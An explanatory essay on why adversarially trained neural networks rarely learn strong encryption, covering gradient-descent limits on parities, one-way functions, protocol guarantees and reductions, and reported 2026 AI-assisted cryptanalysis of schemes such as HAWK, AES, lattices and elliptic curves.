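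Their system is also trained to reduce leakage directly. A separate network uses what Eve receives to try to pick the matching message out of 512 candidates, and the encryptor is penalized when that network succeeds. The network's success rate gives only a lower bound on the mutual information, and that bound can never exceed 9 bits, so the encryptor can avoid the penalty just by confusing one more trained network.

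## Why does training rarely find strong encryption?

Neural networks can easily compute strong ciphers. A learned cipher can still turn out weak because training fails to find a strong one, or because the Eve used in training cannot distinguish strong ciphers from weak ones. These two failures have related mathematical causes.

### Networks can compute strong ciphers

A computer runs any standard cipher as a long sequence of simple operations on bits, and a few network units can reproduce each operation. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs*, give a formula for XOR that uses only ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. If 1 stands for the bit 0 and −1 for the bit 1, XOR becomes multiplication, and

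a × b = ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(−a − b) − ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b)

This gives 2 − 1 = 1 when a and b are equal and 0 − 1 = −1 when they differ. Chen and colleagues also convert whole circuits of logic gates into ReLU networks that are larger only by a constant factor. The hand-built AES network that Shamir, Gerault and colleagues attacked is a working example, since it correctly encrypts every message made of ordinary bits.

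Very simple networks may be enough. The main result of Chen and colleagues concerns generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator turns random numbers into artificial data and a discriminator tries to tell these from real data. They proved that if *local pseudorandom generators* exist, a generator with a small, fixed number of layers can fool every discriminator of feasible size while its output stays far from the real distribution. Much of the theory of GANs had assumed that a generator that fools all of these discriminators must have learned the real distribution. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string, called the seed, into a longer one that no feasible program can tell from truly random bits. It is local if each output bit depends on only a few bits of the seed.

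Researchers trained four discriminators, with one to four hidden layers, to tell a generator's output from random bits. The generator stretches a 50-bit seed to 200 bits, and each output bit is the XOR of three seed bits and the AND of two others. The generator can produce at most 2⁵⁰ of the 2²⁰⁰ possible strings, so its output is far from uniform, yet none of the discriminators could tell it from random bits.

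Alice and Bob can build a cipher from a generator like this by sharing the seed as their key, stretching it, and XORing the result with the message. Moraitaki and Pulling (2026) prove in *Lecture 4*, notes from a Massachusetts Institute of Technology course, that this gives computational secrecy. If the stretched key were truly random, the cipher would be a one-time pad, and Eve could not tell two encrypted messages apart. So if she can tell them apart, she can also tell the generator's output from random bits.

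The four discriminators failed against the 50-bit generator, even though an attacker could break it by trying all 10¹⁵ or so seeds. With a long enough seed, a small network of this kind would be a strong short-key cipher if the assumption holds, but Chen and colleagues think it "quite unlikely" that ordinary GAN training would ever produce one.

### Why gradient descent misses them

Researchers have studied the limits of gradient descent most closely on *parities*. A parity is the XOR of a chosen subset of bits, and n bits have 2ⁿ subsets. The learner sees random n-bit strings with their parities and has to predict the parity of new strings without being told which subset was chosen.

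Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, trained networks that were wide enough to compute any parity of a string of bits. Learning became harder as the strings got longer. At around 30 bits, the networks did no better than guessing after any reasonable amount of training.

The gradient contains almost no information about which parity is the target. Let h(x) be the target parity of string x, written as 1 or −1, and let g(x) be the rate at which the network's output for x changes as one parameter increases. If the loss is the squared error, the gradient for that parameter depends on the target only through the average of h(x) × g(x) over all strings, which is the correlation between g and the target.

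Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all strings, so their correlation with each other is zero. Geometrically, they are like perpendicular axes. The squares of g's correlations with all 2ⁿ parities therefore add up to at most the average of g², just as the squared coordinates of a point add up to its squared distance from the origin. With so many parities to share this total, each gets very little on average. Adding up over all the parameters gives the theorem:

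variance of the gradient ≤ G² / 2ⁿ

The variance here is over the random choice of target parity. G measures how sensitive the network's output is to its parameters, and does not depend on the target. The square root of the variance is the typical size of the useful signal. In a gradient estimated from M random examples, the sampling noise is roughly G/√M, so the signal stands out only when M is around 2ⁿ or more:

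| Bits | Largest possible variance | Typical signal | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 G² | 0.5 G | about 4 |
| 16 | 0.000015 G² | 0.004 G | about 65,000 |
| 128 | 3 × 10⁻³⁹ G² | 5 × 10⁻²⁰ G | about 3 × 10³⁸ |

At 128 bits, this signal is so small that rounding would erase it if a computer added it to a gradient of ordinary size. The bound holds for every architecture, so a bigger or deeper network does not help.

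Yet parities are easy to learn by other means. Each example gives a linear equation, with one unknown per bit for whether that bit is in the subset. Gaussian elimination, the method taught at school for solving simultaneous equations, can use these equations to identify a 128-bit parity from about 130 examples in a fraction of a second.

The theorem does not quite prove that gradient descent must fail. As *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out, an algorithm could reconstruct the parity from the gradients on individual examples, because each gradient depends on its example's label. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, mention networks contrived so that training them amounts to Gaussian elimination, but only a designer who already knew the solution would build one.

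#### From parities to ciphers

Alice and Bob seem to have an easier task than this learner, because any cipher will do as long as they both use it, while the learner has to find a particular secret subset. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues attributed the difficulty to the random choice of target, and noted that a suitable network can learn a parity fixed in advance, such as the XOR of all the bits.

Shoshani and Shamir have since shown that fixing the target does not help the simplest standard networks, which are ReLU networks with one hidden layer and the usual random starting parameters, trained with a little random noise added at each step. For any single parity over enough bits, the gradient is exponentially small at nearly every random starting point. Training is therefore little more than a random walk, and the number of steps needed grows exponentially with the number of bits in the parity.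 Because of the constants in the theorem, it is informative about training runs of ordinary length only for parities over hundreds of bits. It does not cover deeper networks.

The one-time pad needs only small parities, since each ciphertext bit is the XOR of one message bit and one key bit. Abadi and Andersen's main experiment used 16 message bits and 16 key bits, which gives 256 possible pairs. The theorem of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also covers smaller sets of candidates, and here it implies that the signal for finding one particular pair is at most G/16. With minibatches of 4,096 examples, the noise is about G/64, so the signal can stand out. With minibatches of 512, the noise is about G/23, much closer to the limit on the signal. This may be part of the reason fewer of Abadi and Andersen's runs succeeded with the smaller size.

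A strong short-key cipher passes the message through many rounds of mixing, until every ciphertext bit depends on nearly every bit of the message and key. If Bob's network had all the rounds right except one, its output would still look like random guesses. Its loss would be about the same as that of a network that had learned nothing, so the gradient would not guide training towards the correct rule.

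Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed a milder form of this problem with pictures. Their network received several small images, each showing a line that sloped up or down, and had to determine whether the number of downward lines was odd or even. When they trained it only on the final answer, it learned slowly, and with enough images it made no progress in 20,000 steps. When they also gave the network each line's direction during training, it learned much faster, in runs of 2,500 steps.

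A designer could teach networks a strong cipher round by round by supplying the correct output of every round. But the designer would already need the cipher to produce those outputs, and could simply give it to the agents instead.

Coutinho and colleagues report a result that seems to contradict this. In one of the insecure ciphers they found, a ciphertext bit was the XOR of seven bits. However, their network has XOR built into its design, and its messages had only eight bits. Alice and Bob also arrived at this seven-bit combination by chance and did not have to match a target. Shoshani and Shamir cite similar but slight progress in networks with an unusual activation function and whole-number starting weights.

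### Short keys need one-way functions

A one-time pad uses up a key as long as the message, so a practical learned cipher would have to use a shorter one. The function that Alice's network computes must then be practically impossible to reverse without the key, and mixing many bits is not enough to ensure this.

Cryptographers call such a function a *one-way function*. It is easy to compute, but given the output for a random input, no feasible program has more than a negligible chance of finding an input that produces it. Moraitaki and Pulling give the example of adding up part of a list of numbers. Adding 23, 47 and 58 to get 128 is quick, but working out which of the numbers 14, 23, 31, 47, 58 and 76 add up to 128 takes longer. For a list of several hundred large numbers, nobody knows a feasible method.

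Impagliazzo and Luby proved in *One-Way Functions Are Essential for Complexity Based Cryptography* (1989) that secret messages longer than the key are possible only if one-way functions exist. In their textbook chapter *Theoretical Constructions of Symmetric-Key Primitives*, Katz and Lindell likewise call these functions necessary for any "non-trivial" cryptography with shared keys.

*Lecture 14 (Notes)* (Svensson, 2018) describes how an Eve with time to try every key can win the two-message game. She chooses a message of all zeros and one other message. When she receives the ciphertext, she checks whether any key would turn the zeros into it, and answers "zeros" if one does. She is always right if Alice encrypted the zeros, and if Alice encrypted the other message, she is wrong only when some key happens to turn the zeros into the same ciphertext.

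Suppose Eve can try every key and must guess which of two messages was encrypted. She is unsure only when the ciphertext decrypts to one message under one key and to the other under a different key. There are too few keys for this to happen often. Even if the message is only one bit longer than the key, Eve can find a second message for which it happens at most half the time, so she wins at least 75 per cent of games. With a 128-bit key and a random 256-bit message, it happens less than once in 10³⁸ games.

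Only the time it takes to search the keys stops Eve. Svensson shows that she could find the key quickly if P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it. Even a proof would not be enough for cryptography, because a cipher has to be hard to break for nearly every key, and the proof might only show that some instances of a problem are hard. Moraitaki and Pulling note that P and NP might differ without any one-way functions existing.

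By a similar argument, the cipher itself provides the one-way function, assuming Alice's messages are at least twice as long as the key. Her network defines a function that takes a key and a message and returns the ciphertext and the message. This function is easy to compute by running the network. Inverting it means finding a key that turns the given message into the given ciphertext.

Suppose that some feasible program could often find a key that encrypts a given message to a given ciphertext. Eve could pick two random messages, A and B, and run the program on A and the ciphertext she receives. If Alice encrypted A, the program would often find a key. If Alice encrypted B, there would almost certainly be no key to find, because so few messages can produce any one ciphertext. Eve could then identify which message Alice encrypted noticeably more often than by guessing. So a learned short-key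 cipher can be secure only if the function that Alice's network computes is one-way.

Conversely, if one-way functions exist, cryptographers can use them to build pseudorandom generators. Svensson explains how these generators let an n-bit key protect a message whose length is any power of n, such as n² or n³ bits. A network could therefore, in principle, encrypt with a short key. But training would have to discover a new one-way function, and the only pressure toward one comes from an Eve that fails to invert the current function.

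Designers also couldn't expect to prove that training had found strong encryption, because such a proof would show that P and NP differ. Even weaker claims are hard to prove. Chen and colleagues considered a generator whose output is only modestly longer than its seed. A proof, without assumptions, that it fools discriminators with few layers and only slightly more units than there are output bits would be a breakthrough on questions about logic circuits that have been open for decades. Designers of conventional ciphers can't prove these things either, but they can choose a function that cryptanalysts have attacked for years, while a newly trained network hasn't been tested this way.

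### What a trained Eve can miss

A trained Eve will fail to break a strong cipher. MIT's *Lecture 5* (2026) covers the general result that no feasible method can learn every function in a class that includes pseudorandom functions, meaning functions that no feasible program can tell from random ones. This holds whatever form the learner's answer takes, so a better network architecture would not help Eve.

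Suppose Alice and Bob share a 128-bit key that selects a subset of 128 positions. To send one bit, Alice draws a fresh random 128-bit string and computes the parity of its bits at the selected positions. She sends the string openly, followed by the message bit XORed with that parity. Bob knows the subset, so he can compute the parity and XOR it out to recover the message bit.

An Eve that trains on past messages has to learn a random 128-bit parity. The theorem of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues implies that its gradient would contain almost no useful signal, so its accuracy should stay at 50 per cent however large it was and however long it trained. The cipher would therefore pass a test against a trained eavesdropper, even though an eavesdropper who knew roughly 130 of the messages could recover the whole key by Gaussian elimination.

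This cipher becomes much harder to break if Alice flips a small fraction of the masked bits at random. Some of the equations are then wrong, and elimination spreads the errors until the answer is useless. Recovering the key becomes a problem called *learning parity with noise*, which cryptographers assume is hard. Bob can fix the flipped bits with ordinary error correction. A gradient-trained Eve would do equally badly against both versions, so a designer could not tell from its results which one is easy to break.

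The same blind spot can hide leaks in a cipher that uses a fresh key for every message. Suppose Alice masks the first 15 bits of a 16-bit message with 15 random key bits, and the last bit with the XOR of all 15. If Eve XORs all the ciphertext bits together, the key bits cancel out, and the result reveals whether the message contains an odd or even number of 1s. In the setup used by Coutinho and colleagues, Eve has to tell which of two known messages Alice encrypted, so she could use this leak. To discover it, her network would have to compute the parity of 32 bits, 16 from the ciphertext and 16 from one of the messages, which is about the size at which the networks trained by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues stopped making progress.

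#### Neural networks as code-breakers

Gohr (2019) is the best-known evidence against Abadi and Andersen's view, published three years earlier, that it was "improbable that neural networks would become great at cryptanalysis". Gohr attacked Speck32/64, a small conventional cipher that encrypts 32 bits at a time in 22 rounds. The network's task was to tell whether a pair of ciphertexts came from two plaintexts with a particular XOR difference or was random data, not to recover messages. Cryptanalysts call such a program a distinguisher.

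Gohr's code repository, *deep speck*, contains trained distinguishers for versions of Speck with five to eight rounds, and an attack that recovers the key of an 11-round version. Besides the network, that attack used a conventional technique to cover more rounds, by predicting how differences pass through the earlier ones, and a carefully designed search to choose which keys to try. Later researchers attacked 14 rounds with improved versions, partly by trying every possible value of the key material for one round.

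The networks in these attacks picked up on patterns that strong conventional distinguishers had missed, but *A Deeper Look at Machine Learning-Based Cryptanalysis* argues that ordinary analysis could have found them too. Its experiments show that Gohr's network relied mainly on how often particular differences occur between the two ciphertexts, and also on the differences one and two rounds earlier. The paper uses this finding to build a distinguisher that has no neural network but is about as accurate as Gohr's and just as efficient.

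This result can be read in favour of either side. The network's results led specialists to a weakness that they then learned to exploit, which is a contribution to cryptanalysis. But the network found statistical patterns of a familiar kind, in a cipher with most of its rounds removed, after people had set up the problem to make those patterns visible. The full cipher has 22 rounds, and each additional round weakens the correlations that gradient descent needs.

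The parity results suggest that this limit is inherent in gradient descent on raw ciphertexts. It may not apply to every trained attacker. For example, a language-model agent can write an attack program that uses Gaussian elimination, which a vanishing gradient doesn't affect.

### When the opponent keeps changing

Even a leak that Eve could learn may go undetected because Alice and Bob train against her. Every improvement on one side changes the other side's loss function, whereas in ordinary training the loss function stays fixed while the network learns to reduce it.

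A toy version shows how training can fail to settle. Alice and Bob control a single number x, and Eve controls a single number y. Alice and Bob's loss is x × y, and Eve's loss is the negative of that. The solution is x = y = 0, where neither side can improve by changing its own number. With step size η, gradient descent subtracts ηy from x and adds ηx to y. If both sides move at once, x² + y² grows by a factor of 1 + η² at each step, so the point (x, y) spirals away from the solution. If they take turns with small steps, the point circles the solution forever. Real networks are far more complicated and sometimes settle, but they aren't guaranteed to.

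This makes it hard to know when to stop training. Coutinho and colleagues found no clear notion of convergence, so they ended a run when Bob's error was close to zero and Eve did no better than guessing, or gave up after 100,000 rounds. A rule like this can stop training when Eve has only temporarily fallen behind. That did no harm in their experiment, because they could read the finished cipher as a formula. With an unreadable network, the rule would accept ciphers that Eve had only temporarily failed to break along with secure ones. Abadi and Andersen's one promising public-key run, whose success did not last under further training, may have been such a case.

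The outcome also depends on how much Eve can compute. Coutinho and colleagues' more successful Eve, which also trained far more than Alice and Bob, could compute four XOR combinations per message bit, or 64 for a 16-bit message. The bits of a 16-bit ciphertext alone have 65,535 possible XOR combinations, and each extra bit doubles that number. If Eve's capacity grows only in proportion to message length, the share of combinations she can compute shrinks rapidly as messages get longer.

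In theory, a large enough Eve would solve the problem, but no one can train a network of the size required. Chen and colleagues note that if discriminators may be exponentially large, a generator that fools all of them has matched the target distribution. For leaks that consist of XOR relations, a designer can do better with Gaussian elimination than with a trained Eve. Running it on a few hundred pairs of plaintexts and ciphertexts, rounded to bits, would expose the single leaked bit in the 16-bit example almost at once.

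## What do prescribed protocols guarantee?

A designer who gives agents a published protocol also depends on unproved assumptions, but can state exactly what they are. One example is TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol that protects web traffic, which works just as well between two agents. The agents agree on a key, check who is at the other end, and then encrypt their messages. In 2026, AI systems found weaknesses in schemes designed for each of these tasks, though most of the weaknesses were theoretical or affected rejected candidates or weakened versions.

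### One message, step by step

Suppose Alice is a clinic's agent and wants to send "test positive" to Bob, an agent at a hospital. They have never been in contact and share no key. Key agreement lets them create one while Eve watches. The original method, which Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published in 1976, uses powers and remainders. Everybody, including Eve, knows a prime number and a base, here 101 and 2:

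1. Alice picks a secret number, 17, and sends the remainder when 2¹⁷ is divided by 101, which is 75.
2. Bob picks 29 and sends the remainder for 2²⁹, which is 59.
3. Alice raises 59 to the power 17, and Bob raises 75 to the power 29. Both get the remainder 15, because both have computed 2 to the power 17 × 29.

Eve has seen 75 and 59 but not 15. The obvious way to find 15 is to work out which power of 2 gives 75, which is called the discrete logarithm problem. That takes at most 100 attempts here, but nobody has published a feasible method for well-chosen primes with thousands of bits. Most connections use a variant that replaces the remainders with points on an elliptic curve. For decades, the best general attack on a good curve took about as many steps as the square root of the number of points, or 2¹²⁸ steps for a curve with 2²⁵⁶ points.

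Alice and Bob delete 17 and 29 afterwards, so a thief who later copies everything on Bob's machine still cannot decrypt a recording of the conversation.

A large quantum computer could compute discrete logarithms quickly, so NIST has also standardized ML-KEM, a method that should resist quantum attacks. Alice sends a fresh public key, and Bob uses it to encrypt a random secret that only Alice can recover. Eve would have to solve linear equations that contain small errors. This is similar to learning parity with noise, but it uses remainders after division by 3,329 instead of bits. It amounts to finding the point in a high-dimensional grid, or lattice, that is closest to a given point. ML-KEM's equations follow a regular pattern, so cryptographers call its lattice structured. The pattern keeps the keys small but might also help an attacker.

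Key agreement is enough against Eve, who only listens, but Alice cannot tell from it who sent the 59. An attacker who could write to the channel might have answered in Bob's place. Bob therefore signs the exchange with a private key, and Alice checks the signature with the matching public key, which she finds in Bob's certificate. Hurst (2026), in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, explains how a browser decides whether to trust a certificate. A certificate authority, an organization that vouches for the owners of keys, must have signed it, and a root authority on the browser's built-in list must have signed the certificate authority's own certificate. Agents can use the same system, and Bob can ask Alice for a certificate too.

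Alice and Bob then turn their shared secret into keys for authenticated encryption. One common method runs the AES cipher on a counter (1, 2, 3 and so on) and XORs the results with the message, as if they were a one-time pad. Alice also attaches a tag to expose tampering. In a toy version, she and Bob share two secret numbers between 0 and 100, a = 37 and b = 20. The tag for a message m is the remainder of a × m + b on division by 101, so the message 5 gets the tag 3. An attacker who changes the message to 6 must raise the tag by a, but the tag 3 doesn't reveal a, because every possible a fits it with some value of b. The attacker must guess, and succeeds one time in 101. Real systems use far larger numbers and a formula that handles long messages.

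| Step | Main assumptions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Key agreement | The discrete logarithm or lattice problem is hard, and the agents' random numbers are unpredictable | Eve cannot tell the shared secret from a random one |
| Authentication | Nobody can forge signatures or steal Bob's private key, and the authorities vouch only for the right owners | Alice shares the secret with Bob, not an impostor |
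| Authenticated encryption | The cipher's output looks random, and no counter value repeats under one key | Eve cannot tell two messages of equal length apart, and Bob detects any change |

None of these steps hides how long a message is or when Alice sends it.

Key agreement is the step that matters most against a passive eavesdropper who can store a lot of traffic, because anyone who later learns to break it can decrypt every recorded conversation that relied on it. A failure of authentication does not expose past messages in this way: someone who learns to forge signatures next year can impersonate Bob from then on, but cannot read this year's messages.

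### What a reduction proves

Cryptographers connect a protocol's guarantee to its assumptions with a type of proof called a reduction. They suppose that some program breaks the protocol, and show how to use that program to solve a problem assumed to be hard.

Consider a simple protocol in which Alice multiplies her message by the shared secret. If the message is 42, she computes 42 × 15 = 630 and sends the remainder, 24. Bob reverses the multiplication. Suppose Eve has a program that wins the two-message game against this protocol with advantage ε. The solver's problem is to look at Alice's and Bob's public numbers and a third number, Z, and decide whether Z is their shared secret or a random number. It works like this:

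1. The solver gives the two public numbers to Eve's program.
2. The program chooses two messages. The solver picks one by tossing a coin, multiplies it by Z and returns the result.
3. If the program names the right message, the solver answers "shared secret". Otherwise it answers "random".

If Z is random, the result is equally likely to be any number, whichever message the solver picked, so the program is right exactly half the time. If Z is the shared secret, the program is attacking the real protocol and is right with probability 1/2 + ε. The probability that the solver answers "shared secret" is therefore ε higher when Z is the shared secret than when Z is random. If no feasible solver can achieve a noticeable difference, no feasible Eve can have a noticeable advantage.

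The proof never looks inside Eve's program, so it covers attacks that nobody has invented.

The guarantee still depends on the assumption, which in this example is false. Half the remainders from 1 to 100 are squares, meaning that they can be produced by multiplying some number by itself, and a fast test identifies them. A power of 2 is a square exactly when its exponent is even. Eve tests 75 and 59 and finds that neither is a square, so both secret exponents are odd. Their product is also odd, so the shared secret is not a square. The ciphertext, 24, is a square, so the message must be a non-square. Eve has ruled out half the messages without finding the secret exponents, 17 and 29, or the shared secret, 15. In the two-message game, she could choose a square and a non-square and win every time.

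The reduction is valid, but the problem it relies on is easy to solve, and a larger prime would not change that. Real protocols avoid the leak by using only a carefully chosen subset of the remainders.

Proofs can also contain mistakes. Fluri and colleagues report that the language model Claude Mythos 5 exposed an error in the published security proof of KINDI, an early candidate for post-quantum encryption. The model's attack relies on how the receiver reacts to ciphertexts, so an Eve who only listens could not use it, but the proof was supposed to rule it out. Researchers can reduce this risk by writing reductions in a language that a computer can check, as they have done for ML-KEM with a tool called EasyCrypt.

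### From a proof to working code

A reduction applies to the mathematical description of a protocol, not to the software that agents run. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found exploitable vulnerabilities in several major cryptographic libraries. These came from programming errors, not from flaws in the underlying algorithms.

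Testing cannot find all such errors. Code for multiplying very large numbers splits them into pieces and carries digits from one piece to the next. If a carrying mistake affects one input in 2⁶⁴, a machine that runs a billion random tests per second would take about 580 years on average to find it. An attacker who understands the mistake can directly construct an input that triggers it.

Verified implementations come with a machine-checked proof that covers every input. The proof can establish that the code computes what the specification requires and never reads or writes memory it shouldn't. It can also show that no branch or memory address depends on a secret, which removes a common way for the running time to reveal the key. Firefox has included verified code from the HACL* project since 2017, and Chrome uses elliptic-curve arithmetic that the tool Fiat Cryptography generates together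 with a proof.

These proofs assume that the formal specification describes the intended algorithm, which somebody has to check, and that the compiler and processor behave as expected. Verified code also doesn't protect an agent that writes its key to a log file, and a verified program that correctly implements a weak algorithm is still insecure.

### Language models as cryptanalysts

For most of the history of modern cryptography, a small community of specialists tested its assumptions. In July 2026, Fluri and colleagues released a benchmark to measure how well language models can do the same work. It has 191 tasks, most of which come from four competitions in which NIST invited cryptographers to propose new standards and attack each other's proposals.

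The first tier contains 49 schemes with known practical breaks. Five models each broke between 32 and 42 of them (65 to 86 per cent). When a model failed, it had usually identified the right kind of weakness but ran out of budget before producing a working attack. Some of the successes may be recall, since the attacks are published. Fluri and colleagues therefore read the models' working and found that in many cases the model had used a different attack or a variant of the known one.

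The second tier has 142 schemes without a published practical attack. The models broke between 6 and 12 of these at full strength, and between 24 and 61 of the versions with shorter keys or fewer rounds. The results for the weakened versions are harder to interpret because a language model helped weaken the schemes and sometimes accidentally introduced flaws that the models then exploited.

The most striking attack recovers the full 128-bit key of SpoC, an authenticated-encryption scheme, with only two queries. Two of the models found it independently, and Fluri and colleagues believe it was previously unknown.

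We can learn a lot from these results about ciphers that nobody has examined closely. Some had looked secure mainly because no specialist had spent enough time on them. The results have little bearing on the ciphers in everyday use, because the benchmark leaves out all the winners of the competitions except AES, and many of its schemes dropped out early and attracted little attention afterwards.

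### Symmetric ciphers

AES and similar ciphers are symmetric, meaning that Alice and Bob use the same key. Cryptanalysts measure their progress against such a cipher by how many of its rounds they can attack. Fluri and colleagues list the strongest published attacks that are still too expensive to run, including these:

| Cipher | Rounds attacked | Rounds in the full cipher | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|
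| AES-128 | 7 | 10 | 2⁹⁹ |
| ChaCha | 7 | 20 | 2¹⁴⁸ |
| Present-80 | 29 | 31 | 2⁷⁹ |
| Speck-32/64 | 14 | 22 | 2⁶¹ |

Present-80 has an 80-bit key, so the attack on 29 rounds is only about twice as fast as trying every key. The number of steps an attack needs can also rise abruptly from one round to the next. For AES, it is about 2¹⁶ for five rounds, 2⁴⁰ for six and 2¹⁰⁰ for seven.

In July 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had improved an attack on seven-round AES. The attack builds a huge table of intermediate results, then searches it for matches. Earlier versions had to try 256 values of one unknown quantity at each lookup. The model found a fingerprint that stays the same whichever value is correct, so one lookup replaces 256. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but with further improvements the whole attack runs 200 to 800 times faster.

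This does not threaten any message. The attack it builds on requires Alice to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ (about 4 × 10³¹) messages of Eve's choosing under one key, and the full cipher has three more rounds than the version attacked.

An attack on LEA, a lesser-known cipher, was more dramatic. LEA is an international standard for small devices and has 24 rounds. The best previous attack on 13 rounds needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages. Mythos Preview's new attack needs 2³⁰ encrypted messages and less than an hour on a desktop computer. The full cipher remains unbroken, but estimates of its safety margin were based on less scrutiny than AES has had.

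The cost of this research has also changed. The AES result took about a week and $100,000 of computing. Early runs ended with a report that there was nothing easy to find in such a well-studied cipher, and a researcher had to keep prompting the model to look for new ideas. Two people then spent nearly a month checking the result.

### Public-key schemes

Key agreement and signatures belong to public-key cryptography. Each scheme depends on a highly structured mathematical problem, and a discovery about that structure can weaken the scheme at every key size. The AI discoveries of 2026 have affected public-key schemes more seriously than symmetric ciphers.

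The first concerned HAWK, a signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review in a NIST competition for post-quantum signatures. Mythos Preview found a previously unexploited symmetry in the lattice that HAWK uses. The discovery took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. Exploiting it reduced the expected number of steps needed to recover the private key for HAWK-256, the smallest version, from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to break, but according to Anthropic they would need keys twice as long to provide the security originally claimed for them, which removes much of HAWK's appeal.

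The Hacker News (2026) reported that NIST still listed HAWK as a candidate on 29 July, the day after the announcement. *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026) reports that HAWK's designers then withdrew it. No product used HAWK. If one had, the attack would have let someone forge Bob's signature but not read his messages.

#### The lattice papers of 30 November

About 70 per cent of the browser traffic that reaches the network company Cloudflare relies on ML-KEM, according to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026). On 30 November, Anthropic released four papers on lattices written by an internal version of Claude. One presents a new way for a quantum computer to attack ML-KEM and its companion signature scheme, ML-DSA. The other three support the security of lattice-based encryption.

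The attack runs in quasi-polynomial time, which grows only slightly faster than polynomial time as the keys get longer. This is close to a complete break under the asymptotic definition of security, which counts an attack as feasible if it takes polynomial time. But the attack is useless at the key sizes people use. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, estimated that it would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations even at the lowest security level, compared with 2²⁵⁶ to try every key of a 256-bit cipher.

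Computer scientists call such an algorithm "galactic" because its advantage appears only for inputs of astronomical size. The panel expects researchers to make the attack more efficient, but considers it an open question whether they could ever make it practical. It also found that the attack gives no advantage to ordinary computers, or to quantum computers against lattices with less structure. Designers who can accept larger keys could therefore avoid the attack by using those lattices. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that Anthropic said the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices".

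#### Weaknesses in cryptography already in use

On 2 December, three US agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but said there was no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA said that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. It named neither the companies nor the algorithms (Sabin, 2026, *NSA urges immediate shift to safer, new encryption*). It told operators of the most sensitive government systems to remove several methods that websites, software makers and cryptocurrencies use. Matishak and Martin point out that the NSA did not call these methods broken and does not approve any of them for those systems anyway.

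Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name an algorithm or publish their methods, but they said the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers.

The evidence since then points to elliptic curves:

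- Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), published on 3 December, announced that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will reject certificates from authorities whose keys use P-256, a common elliptic curve. Google did not say that P-256 is broken.
- The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum cryptocurrency, warned that today's computers can attack a system used by privacy apps such as Tornado Cash. It considers ordinary wallets safe, according to Abrams (2026), in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*.
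- The New York Times reported, from unnamed sources, that the weakness affects a "weaker version" of elliptic-curve cryptography and requires no quantum computer. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption*, relays that Anthropic had known of it since at least October and that OpenAI replicated it in November.

The severity is still unknown. In *What AI math is like*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik (2026) mentions a rumoured attack in which the number of steps grows with the cube root of n. If n is the number of points on the curve, breaking a 256-bit curve would take about 2⁸⁵ steps instead of 2¹²⁸. Vitalik says attacks on some existing systems would then be practical but "very very expensive".

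A 384-bit curve would still take 2¹²⁸ steps under such an attack. That could explain why Chrome still accepts P-384, although Google has not given this reason. However, Ethereum's ordinary wallets also use a 256-bit curve. If the foundation is right that these wallets are safe, the attack is either too expensive to threaten them or works only on curves with some special property.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

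In October 2026, an AI system at OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, another discovery that year that sounded as though it should undermine all encryption. The hypothesis holds that every method for solving 3-SAT needs at least 2^(δn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed δ above zero. Solving 3-SAT means finding true-or-false values of n variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each on up to three variables.

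The refutation does not make 3-SAT easy. An algorithm that takes 2^(n/log n) steps, for example, would refute the hypothesis but still be far slower than any polynomial-time algorithm. P might still differ from NP, and one-way functions might still exist. Ciphers that rely on one-way functions need attacks to take more than polynomial time, but not fully exponential time.

The refutation also has little effect on AES. If Eve knows a message and its ciphertext, she can write the search for the key as a 3-SAT problem, but she needs a variable for every logic gate in the cipher. A compact circuit for AES-128 has roughly 30,000 gates, so the problem has roughly 30,000 variables. A 3-SAT method that took only 2^(n/100) steps for n variables would be a major advance, but it would still need about 2³⁰⁰ steps here, while trying every key takes 2¹²⁸. Vitalik lists the refutation among recent AI discoveries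 and judges that most of them appear galactic.

Elliptic curves may be more vulnerable. In the Slovak news item *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, kjfriedo reports that after the refutation, researchers in Bochum including Akshima and Kiltz posted an algorithm for ordinary computers that finds elliptic-curve discrete logarithms in subexponential time. This changes a long-standing belief about how the running time grows, but the growth rate alone does not determine the running time for a 256-bit curve.

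Subexponential attacks do not necessarily make a system insecure either. RSA, an older public-key system based on factoring, has faced them for decades, and its users compensate with longer keys. The NSA suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet move to post-quantum methods. Elliptic curves became popular because they offered similar security with 256-bit keys, so a practical subexponential attack on them would remove their main advantage.

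### Replacing a broken part

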